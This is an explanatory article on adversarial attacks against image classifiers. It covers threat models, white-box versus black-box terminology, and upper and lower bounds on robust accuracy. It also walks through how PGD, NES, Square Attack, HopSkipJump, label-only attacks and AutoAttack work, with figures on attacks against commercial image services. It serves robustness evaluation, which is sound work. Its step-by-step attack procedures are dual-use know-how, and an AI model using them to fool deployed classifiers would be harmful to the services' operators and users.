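# Classifying Adversarial Attacks as White-Box or Black-Box and Stating the Threat Model in Robustness Evaluation

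## Adversarial attacks, robust accuracy and threat models

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a trained machine-learning model err by altering its input, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In the best-studied case, the model is an image classifier, and the alteration is too small to mislead a person but still changes the model's answer. The weakness predates deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites work from 2004 that fooled linear spam filters. It also cites work from 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to build adversarial examples for neural networks. Gradients show how to adjust each input value to increase the model's error.

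Researchers usually classify attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, weights and any defense, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's internals. But people apply these terms variously to the information an attack algorithm uses from the model, the access the tester has, and the attacker a robustness claim covers. For example, a company testing its own classifier has the weights, but it may run an algorithm that uses only predicted labels, and it may want a conclusion that holds against outsiders who can only upload pictures. The test could be called white-box because of the company's access, or black-box because of the algorithm or the outsiders' limited access.

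### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

A classifier *f* takes an input *x* and returns a score for each class; its prediction is the class with the highest score. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input *x* with correct label *y* to get *x′* = *x* + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the prediction on *x′* is anything other than *y*. A targeted attack succeeds only if the prediction is a specific wrong class the attacker chose beforehand.

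In theory, an untargeted attack is no harder than a targeted one, because any wrong class will do. In practice, running a targeted attack against each wrong class in turn sometimes beats a single untargeted run. Many untargeted algorithms lower confidence in the right class, while targeted ones raise confidence in another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, recommends trying both. In some applications, only one kind of error matters much. The owner of a malware detector, for example, worries much more about malicious programs that pass as benign than about the reverse.

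The definition needs a limit on δ, because without one the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The usual limit requires a norm of δ (a measure of its size) to be at most ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest single entry, ignoring sign, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no input value changes by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Bounding it limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread over many.

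CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three color channels, giving 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255 that researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so an attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128 and shift the other 3,071 values by as much at the same time. The customary ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure for one norm does not apply to the other. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while an ℓ2 attacker may use the whole 0.5 on one value and shift it by 127 steps, where the ℓ∞ budget allows only 8.

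All this assumes that a small enough change doesn't alter the true class. The assumption fails for large ε. Carlini and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. At 8/255 the assumption mostly holds. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, had altered to fool the team's best model. They estimated human accuracy on AutoAttack's images at about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their original label. The study was small, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that classifiers at this budget shouldn't be judged against a ceiling of 100%.

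Norm budgets also cover only some of what real attackers can do. Someone disguising malware, for example, can make large changes as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but defend norm budgets because they are precise and because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. A model that withstands bounded changes may still fail against those attackers.

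### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. For *n* test pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), it is the fraction for which *f*(*xᵢ* + δ) = *yᵢ* for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Ordinary accuracy is an average that can be estimated well from a decent sample of test images. Robust accuracy averages over the worst case for each image, so an image counts as misclassified if even one allowed δ changes the prediction to a wrong label.

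A single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 17 permitted settings each, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted variants, far too many to check. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, points out that computing robust accuracy exactly for norm budgets is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

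So evaluators search for misclassified inputs instead. A typical attack, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere in the allowed set, moves every input value a small step in the direction that raises the model's error, pulls the result back into the allowed set, and repeats. Finding a misclassified input shows that the model is not robust on that image, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is robust, since a better search might have succeeded. Accuracy after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a badly chosen step size or too few steps will loosen that bound and make the model look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues conclude that if a defense's designers reported 99% robust accuracy and somebody later reduced it to 80%, the number to quote is 80%, because the original result is wrong.

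Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy, namely the share of images for which they can prove the model robust. A verifier computes a region that contains every output the network could produce over the whole allowed set of inputs, then checks that the correct class scores highest everywhere in that region. The simplest version propagates an interval for each input value through the network layer by layer. Because the region is usually larger than the true set of outputs, a proof may fail for an image on which the model is in fact robust. Complete verifiers can in principle determine robust accuracy exactly, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially.

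*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports two networks that show how much the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy varies. Both are CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture, evaluated at the 8/255 budget. The first, trained with certification in mind, classifies 53.69% of unaltered images correctly and 36.69% under AutoAttack, and is provably robust on 35.84%. Its true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, an interval of less than one percentage point. The second, trained only on adversarial examples, does better on unaltered images (73.55%) and under AutoAttack (41.99%), but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and its certified accuracy is roughly zero. Its true robust accuracy could be close to 42% or a good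 deal lower, and the only evidence for the higher value is that a strong attack failed to reduce accuracy further.

Most published figures are of this second, one-sided kind. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 RobustBench models on the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255, with a mean accuracy of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues deliberately leave lower bounds off the leaderboard because certification often badly underestimates the robustness of models that weren't trained for it. That is reasonable for ranking models, but it means that 75.28% is only an upper bound, which a later attack may lower.

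### The parts of a threat model

Every number above depends on conditions such as the norm, the budget and the attacker's goal. A threat model is the full statement of these conditions. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Goals define what counts as success, for instance causing any error or one specific error. Capabilities define what the attacker may do, which for adversarial examples mostly means how far the input may move. Limits on capabilities matter because an unrestricted attacker could flip bits in the stored weights or plant a backdoor during training, and no defense against altered inputs addresses that. Knowledge is what the attacker can see of the model and its defense.

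Jung and Szyller (2026) give a short but complete example of a threat model in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. Their attacker wants to cause a misclassification, targeted or untargeted. The attacker acts only after training, can only add a perturbation within ε, and cannot alter the training data, the training procedure or the weights. The attacker knows the architecture, weights, loss function, gradients and defense mechanism, including the procedure behind any random or certified defense.

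Carlini and colleagues argue that even a paper about a new training method should state its threat model, because a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Suppose a paper claims only that a classifier resists adversarial examples. If every altered input counts, replacing one photograph with another refutes the claim trivially. If the designers can decide afterwards which alterations count, they can exclude every successful attack, and nothing can refute it. Fixing the conditions in advance prevents both problems. It also limits which attacks count as breaking the defense. If a defense promises robustness up to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5, a successful attack with a small ℓ∞ norm may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break, since the designers never promised to withstand it.

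Jung and Szyller add that a single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate but not a reported robust accuracy of 75%, which already accounts for a quarter of the images failing. A stronger attack can contradict that figure if it brings the share of surviving images below 75% under the same threat model and on the same images. This applies only if the designers offer the number as an estimate of robustness. If they claim only that 75% of images survived one named algorithm, no later attack can prove them wrong, but the reader learns little about how the model would fare against an attacker.

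### What the attacker knows, and what a defender may keep secret

"White-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's knowledge, one of the three parts of the threat model. Authors mostly agree on what "white-box" means, but they differ over whether a black-box attacker may query the model, see its confidence values or hold its training data. "Gray-box" covers partial knowledge and has no agreed definition. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to ordinary users, and it justifies white-box analysis as a test against the worst case. An attacker with full knowledge can do anything that an attacker with less knowledge can, so robustness to the first implies robustness to the second, but not the reverse. This implication applies to attackers rather than specific algorithms, so a particular gradient-based algorithm may not beat a particular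 query-based one.

The preference for assuming a well-informed attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannonstated it as "the enemy knows the system". Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning, even for black-box threat models. An attacker may lack the model's weights, but a defender should not assume that the attacker doesn't know which defense is in use.

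That still allows a defender to keep something like a key secret. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions: the defender must be able to replace the secret efficiently if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. They contrast two cases, both involving random numbers. In one, the defender draws a single random vector and adds it to the network's output scores for every image. If the undefended network would return 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and the service returns 2.3, 0.1 and −0.8, anyone who knows the expected scores can subtract them to get the secret vector, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2, which stays the same for every later image. The vector is easy to replace, but it fails the second condition because an attacker can extract it by subtraction.

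Some defenses draw new random numbers each time they classify an image. A defense can legitimately keep these draws secret, since even an attacker who knows the distribution can't use old draws to predict the next one. But this secrecy may not make the defense more robust. Attackers can average their gradients over many draws and look for an input that fools the model on most of them, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a moderate number of draws is often enough even when the space of possible draws is exponentially large. Randomness also makes robustness harder to measure, since the same input may be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Croce and colleagues exclude randomized classifiers from RobustBench partly for that reason.

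The same accuracy figure can mean different things depending on what the attacker is assumed to know. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), an early and influential study of training on adversarial examples, has separate CIFAR-10 tables for white-box attacks on each network and for black-box attacks, which compute the images on a source network and then try them on an independently initialized one. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy in both kinds of test. The black-box result measures how well the model withstands adversarial images computed on another network, and an attacker who obtains the weights might reduce its accuracy much further. If the white-box search was thorough, an attacker without access to the model but with the same budget should do no better than the white-box attacker did.

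The attacker's knowledge is easily left out of a stated threat model. For example, the heading of RobustBench's current main table gives the dataset, the budget of 8/255 and the words "untargeted attack", which cover only the attacker's capability and goal. Readers have to go to Croce and colleagues' paper to learn that the setting is fully white-box, even though AutoAttack, the suite used to produce the scores, contains both white-box and black-box attacks.

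## What attacks need from the target: gradients, scores or labels

An attack that works directly on its target needs feedback on which changes bring the model closer to an error. An attacker without the weights has no gradients, but may still see a confidence score for each class, or only the predicted label. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued for sorting attacks by this information, because readers can't tell from a name like "oracle attack", then common for attacks that use scores, what the attacker learns from a query. Researchers still use their terms "gradient-based", "score-based" and "decision-based", though many now call decision-based attacks "hard-label attacks".

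### Gradients: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, the standard gradient-based attack, repeats a single update:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)) )

Here *x*ₜ is the altered image after *t* steps, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* measures how fast the loss rises with each input value, and the sign function reduces each rate to +1, −1 or 0. The step size is α, and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.

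Suppose three values of a CIFAR-10 image are originally 120, 200 and 35 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. After a few steps the values are 127, 195 and 35, and the gradient of the loss there is 0.9, −0.02 and 0.3. The signs are +, − and +, so the next step gives 129, 193 and 37. The first value may not exceed 128, so the projection reduces it to 128 and leaves the other two unchanged. The step moves the second value by the full 2 even though that value barely affects the loss, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately and moving one less would not allow the others to move more.

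An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one such step, of size ε. Repeating smaller steps usually works better because the gradient changes as the image changes. The starting point seems to matter less. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* ran the multi-step attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different images, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The paper conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better, though it granted that isolated inputs with higher loss might exist.

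Each step needs the architecture and all the weights, because computing the gradient means working backwards through every layer. But one forward and one backward pass give the gradient for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Scores: estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by querying the model. The attacker queries it twice for each input value, once with the value raised slightly and once with it lowered slightly, and estimates the slope for that value from the difference between the two scores. This takes 6,144 queries for one gradient of a CIFAR-10 image, and projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step.

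Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost by changing all the values together, in random directions. They used a technique called natural evolution strategies, or NES. It draws a vector *u* with one normally distributed random number per input value, and queries the model at *x* + σ*u* and *x* − σ*u*, where σ is a small constant. After *n* pairs, the estimated gradient is

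*ĝ* = (1 / 2*n*σ) · Σᵢ [ *P*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − *P*(*x* − σ*u*ᵢ) ] · *u*ᵢ

where *P* is the score of the class that the attacker wants the model to predict. Suppose σ is 0.001 and the score is 0.302 at the first point of a pair and 0.298 at the second. The difference is 0.004, and dividing it by 2σ gives a slope of 2 in the direction *u*, so this pair adds 2*u* to the sum that the attacker averages. If the score had fallen by the same amount, the pair would have added −2*u*. A direction that makes no difference adds nothing.

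The attacker then runs projected gradient descent, using the signs of *ĝ* in place of the signs of the true gradient. A query budget of 10,000 allows 100 steps at 100 queries per estimate.

A rough estimate of the gradient may be enough, even though fifty random directions capture only a little of a gradient with thousands of entries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite experiments with another score-based attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Getting the signs right for the top 20–30% of gradient entries gave success rates above 70%.

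Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on an ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 pixel scale. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the model predict it. They succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They also tested the case where a service returns only the top class and its score, which is close to what some commercial services do. The success rate fell to 93.6%, and the median rose to 49,624 queries.

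### Scores: random search and Square Attack

Random search does without a gradient, even an estimated one. The attacker proposes a change, queries the model, and keeps the change if the scores have moved the right way. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made this efficient by proposing changes to which image classifiers are especially sensitive. The untargeted ℓ∞ version works like this:

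1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each color channel by the full ε, at random.
2. Query the model and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means that the attack has succeeded.
3. Take the side length of a square from a fixed schedule and choose a random position for it.
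4. For each color channel, choose at random between +ε and −ε, and set the whole square to that change from the original image. Clip any value that falls outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Query the model again. Keep the square if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
6. Go back to step 3 until the margin is negative or the query budget runs out.

Suppose a model scores a picture of a cat 0.70 for cat and 0.20 for dog, a margin of 0.50. The attacker adds a green square in the upper left corner, and the scores change to 0.66 and 0.24. This cuts the margin to 0.42, so the attacker keeps the square. The next square raises the margin to 0.45, so the attacker discards it. Throughout the search, nearly every pixel value is changed by the maximum the budget allows, and the search only alters whether each change is up or down.

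The squares shrink over time, much as step sizes do in gradient methods. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and each cover 5% of the area. By the end of a run of 10,000 queries, they are 3 pixels wide.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional image classifiers scan an image with small square filters, and a square patch completely fills more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. They tested this choice on a normally trained ImageNet ResNet-50. Changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random signs, took 401 queries on average. With squares of uniform color, the average was 73 and the median 11, and the attack fooled the model on every image within 10,000 queries. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the images the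 attack broke.

Square Attack's 73 queries are not comparable with the 11,550 for NES, because Ilyas and colleagues required a specific wrong class while Andriushchenko and colleagues accepted any. But under equal conditions, Square Attack did better than several attacks that estimate gradients. It doesn't use gradients, so misleading ones don't affect it, and on a few models with misleading gradients it found more errors than projected gradient descent did.

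Researchers still use Square Attack as a baseline. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), it succeeded on all 100 selected images from each of three datasets. A general-purpose optimizer found much smaller perturbations and matched that success rate on two of the three datasets. Square Attack's perturbations were larger because it uses the full perturbation budget ε from the first query and stops at the first error. Its results can therefore show that an error exists within ε, but not how small a change would have been enough.

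### Labels: walking along the decision boundary

A model's label normally changes only when an input crosses the decision boundary, the surface that separates the images in one class from those in another. When an input is far from the boundary, a small change leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the query about which direction to change the input in. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) says label-only attacks are hard for this reason, because they have to confine their search to a narrow region around the boundary.

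Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute for the missing confidence score. They added random noise to the current image many times and measured how robust the target label was to the noise. This works as a score because an image deep inside the target class keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge. But each substitute score requires many queries, and NES needs many scores. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries per image. One commercial image service at the time charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries, so the median attack would have cost about $6,500.

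Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack is far simpler. It starts with an image the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph. Each round begins with a random move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and checks the label again. The attacker keeps only the moves that leave the label wrong, so the image drifts along the model's decision boundary and gradually comes to look more like the photograph.

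The algorithm also uses the labels to adjust the step size. At small scales the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways moves should leave the image misclassified. If many fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's local curvature, and the algorithm shortens them. On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's final perturbations were smaller than those of one strong gradient-based attack and slightly larger than those of another. It needed many queries to achieve this, in part because each rejected move uses a query but provides very little information.

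HopSkipJump makes use of the rejected moves too. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to estimate a gradient direction from yes-or-no answers at the boundary. For a point *x* on the boundary, the attacker draws *B* random directions *u* of length 1, takes a short step δ along each, and computes

(1 / *B*) · Σ φ(*x* + δ*u*) · *u*

where φ is +1 if the model gets the image wrong and −1 if it gets it right. Directions that lead into the wrong class count positively and the others negatively, so their average points roughly straight across the boundary. The formula resembles the one for NES, but a pair of NES queries also measures how steep the slope is, while φ gives only the side. It also works only near the boundary. Further away, all the answers agree, and the average is just noise.

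Each round of HopSkipJump therefore has three parts:

- A binary search between the current image and the original finds the boundary. The attacker tries the image halfway between them, sees which side it is on, and halves the remaining gap again.
- The attacker estimates the direction, with about 100 queries in the first round and more in later ones.
- The attacker jumps in that direction, halving the length of the jump until the model gets the new image wrong. The next binary search starts from there.

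On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within the usual 8/255 of the original for about 70% of the images after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. Chen and colleagues found that targeted attacks took many more queries. HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10 to reach perturbations comparable to those of a white-box targeted attack, and on ImageNet it didn't reach them within 25,000.

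### What label-only attacks cost now

The counts from 2018 and 2019 are now mostly of historical interest, at least for untargeted attacks on undefended models. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations tend to push nearly every value to the limit, so the more recent ℓ∞ attacks only have to find the right pattern of plus and minus signs. One such attack, RayS, flips the signs in one block of values, uses binary search to measure how far the image must then move before the label changes, and keeps the flip if that distance has shrunk. After going through all the blocks, it splits them in half and starts again. Its successor ADBA saves queries by comparing two candidate patterns directly, without measuring each distance exactly.

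Liu and colleagues improve on RayS and ADBA in two ways. They derive the first sign pattern from the frequencies in the photograph, which takes no queries. They then flip regions that follow the shape of that pattern instead of fixed-size blocks. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images and a budget of 0.05.

| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Within 1,000 | Within 3,000 | Median queries (limit 3,000) |
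|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% | 252 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 93.5% | 99.0% | 100 |
| Liu and colleagues | 55.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 39 |

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defense against score-based attacks, repeats the usual claim that attacks need dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels. That contrast is out of date for this kind of test. Scores probably still help, since Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries and an average of 73, while the new attack needed 39 and 180 on the same type of network with the same budget. But the gap is a factor of about three rather than a hundred, and the figures come from separate experiments on different images.

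The new attack also worked on four commercial image-labeling services. At the same budget, it fooled Google's and Imagga's on every test image, Baidu's on 90% and Tencent's on 75%, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. Models trained to resist adversarial examples were much harder to fool. With 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on about half of the images against one such ImageNet model and on just over a fifth against one such CIFAR-10 model.

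The new attack's lead over HopSkipJump is probably smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues report that HopSkipJump fooled ResNet-50 on only 21% of images after 5,000 queries in their tests. Chen and colleagues had reported a median perturbation of 0.017 for it after the same number of queries, also on a 50-layer ResNet, so more than half of their images were well inside the 0.05 limit. The set-ups differ in detail, but hardly enough to explain such a gap. The new attack's lead over RayS and ADBA doesn't depend on the HopSkipJump result.

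Medians can also mislead, because researchers usually compute them over successful attacks only. In the same experiment, one variant of an attack called Bounce had a median of 8 queries but succeeded on only 22% of the images, the ones that were easy to attack. A query count therefore means little without the success rate, the query budget and the attacker's goal.

Attackers can also combine queries with a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the target. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks under common conditions, and the best label-only attack and the best score-based attack both used a surrogate for guidance. A term like "hard-label" describes what such an attack gets from the target but leaves out the surrogate.

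### Why more information cannot hurt the attacker

The rule that a better-informed attacker can do whatever a less-informed one can also covers the steps in between: whoever has the weights can read off the scores, and whoever has the scores can find the label by picking the highest. Let *A*(labels) be the accuracy that a model keeps against the best possible label-only attack, and define *A*(scores) and *A*(weights) in the same way. Adding options to a set can't make the best option in it any worse, so

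*R* ≤ *A*(weights) ≤ *A*(scores) ≤ *A*(labels)

where *R* is the true robust accuracy. It doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, and it comes first because even the best-informed attacker may miss an error that exists.

The argument holds only if the attackers have the same goal and perturbation budget, and the better-informed one has at least as much computing time and at least as many queries. An attacker with the weights always has enough queries, because they can run a private copy as often as their hardware allows. The condition can fail when one attacker sees scores and the other sees only labels. Suppose one service shows scores but blocks a user after 100 queries, and another shows only labels but accepts a million. Neither attacker can do everything the other can, so the inequality doesn't show which service is safer.

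Experiments measure particular algorithms, not the best possible attack, so an attack that uses less information can have a higher success rate than one that uses more. If a gradient-based attack fools a model on 50% of images and a label-only attack fools it on 60%, an attacker with the weights is still at least as strong as one who sees only labels, because they could run the label-only attack too. The white-box success rate is therefore at least 60%, and the gradient-based attack was a poor choice for that model.

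In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which the order did reverse. They studied services that return scores only for the few most likely classes, a common setting for which they found only one earlier purpose-built attack, by Ilyas and colleagues. Targeted attacks are awkward in this setting. If the service returns only one score, the attacker sees the target class's score only while that class ranks first, and never sees the runner-up's score, which Square Attack needs to compute its margin. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues keeps the target class among those returned by starting from an image of that class and gradually blending in the original.

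Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in the same way and compared it with the older NES version and with SignFlip, a label-only attack that doesn't use the score even when the service provides one. All the attacks were targeted, with up to 100,000 queries per image. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip beat the adapted Square Attack over most of the query range.

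The extra score can't have made the attacker weaker, since anyone who sees it can still run SignFlip. The adapted algorithm just used it poorly. Full scores clearly helped. At 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues report about 20% success for the best label-only attack and close to 100% for attacks with all the scores. They also report over 30% for their adapted Square Attack. If that figure is for the same number of queries, this was one of the query counts at which the single score helped.

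The 20% figure dates from 2023. The results of Liu and colleagues don't replace it, because they are for untargeted attacks. Liu and colleagues expect their starting pattern to be less useful for targeted attacks, which they leave to future work.

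## How AutoAttack is built and how it should be labelled

AutoAttack runs four attacks on the same images and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Three of the attacks compute gradients, but the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores, so people disagree about what to call the suite. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it because designers of defenses kept overestimating robustness, often by relying on a single gradient attack with an unsuitable step size or loss. They fixed all the settings in advance so the suite would not need tuning for each new defense. They offer it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

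### The four attacks

| Attack | What it searches for | What it needs from the model | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | The highest cross-entropy loss within ε | Gradients | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD-T | The highest targeted DLR loss within ε | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 iterations, one per target class |
| FAB-T | The smallest perturbation that reaches a target class | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 iterations, one per target class |
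| Square Attack | The lowest margin within ε, by random search | Scores | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, is projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts itself. The first step size is 2ε. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, that is 16, enough to carry a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD reviews its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of these checkpoints it halves the step size if either condition holds:

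- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD goes back to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Suppose the loss rises in 15 of the first 22 steps. This is below the threshold of 16.5, so APGD cuts the step size from 16 to 8. If the loss then rises in 16 of the next 19 steps, where the threshold is 14.25, the step size stays at 8 until at least iteration 57. The attack can therefore explore the whole allowed set with long steps early, then refine the best image it has found with shorter ones. APGD also uses momentum. After the first step, each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

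The user sets only the number of iterations, and the checkpoints scale with it. A 40-iteration run has its first checkpoint after 9 iterations, so it differs from the first 40 iterations of a 100-iteration run.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary projected gradient descent on 43 models, using the same number of iterations and restarts for each. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy averaging 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often the best. But the best fixed step size varied from model to model, and an evaluator using APGD doesn't have to find it.

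### Two losses, and why rescaling does not affect DLR

The two APGD attacks are designed to increase different losses. Both losses depend on the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Cross-entropy is −log *p*ᵧ, where *p*ᵧ is the probability of the correct class. Its weakness is that it depends on the scale of the logits, even though that scale doesn't affect the model's decisions.

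Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat the logits 6 for cat, 4 for dog, 1 for deer and 0 for frog, with the other classes far below. The probability of cat is about 0.87, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any of the model's predictions, but it pushes the probability of cat so close to 1 that single precision rounds it to exactly 1 and the other probabilities to 0. The gradient depends on these probabilities, so it becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

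The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, avoids this by dividing one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −( *z*ᵧ − max *z*ᵢ ) / ( *z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎ )

Here *z*ᵧ is the logit of the correct class, the maximum is over all the other classes, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat, the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. Any positive factor cancels, and so does any constant added to all the logits. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the image.

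One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests had almost exactly this problem. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. When Croce and Hein divided the model's logits by a constant, which changed none of its predictions, even ordinary projected gradient descent with cross-entropy gave a much more accurate estimate of its robust accuracy.

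The suite uses a targeted version of DLR. For a target class *t*, the loss is

−( *z*ᵧ − *z*ₜ ) / ( *z*₍₁₎ − ( *z*₍₃₎ + *z*₍₄₎ ) / 2 )

The denominator has to change because the old one would sometimes cancel the numerator. If the target is deer, the third-ranked class, the old denominator gives −(6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = −1. The loss stays at −1 for as long as cat ranks first and deer third, so its gradient is zero. With the new denominator, the loss is −5/5.5, or about −0.91, and changes with the logits. The formula needs at least four classes, so it doesn't work for a two-class malware detector.

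APGD-T attacks the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, one after another. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. The suite as a whole is untargeted because the targets only guide the search and any wrong label counts as a success. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR left a lower accuracy than untargeted DLR with five restarts on 35 of 36 models, in a few cases by about 12 points.

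### FAB and Square Attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the suite counts the result as a success if its size is within ε. At each iteration, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat and estimates the distance to it. Suppose the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 2, and the absolute values of that gap's slopes with respect to the input values add up to 80. Moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that shrinks the gap should reduce it by 0.8, so the boundary should be about 2/80 = 0.025 away in the ℓ∞ norm, which is within the budget of 8/255, or 0.031. FAB moves towards the estimated boundary, computes new slopes there because the real boundary is curved, and keeps the closest misclassified image it finds.

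The untargeted version of FAB computes a gradient for every class at every iteration, which takes too much compute with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version handles one boundary at a time, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of classes.

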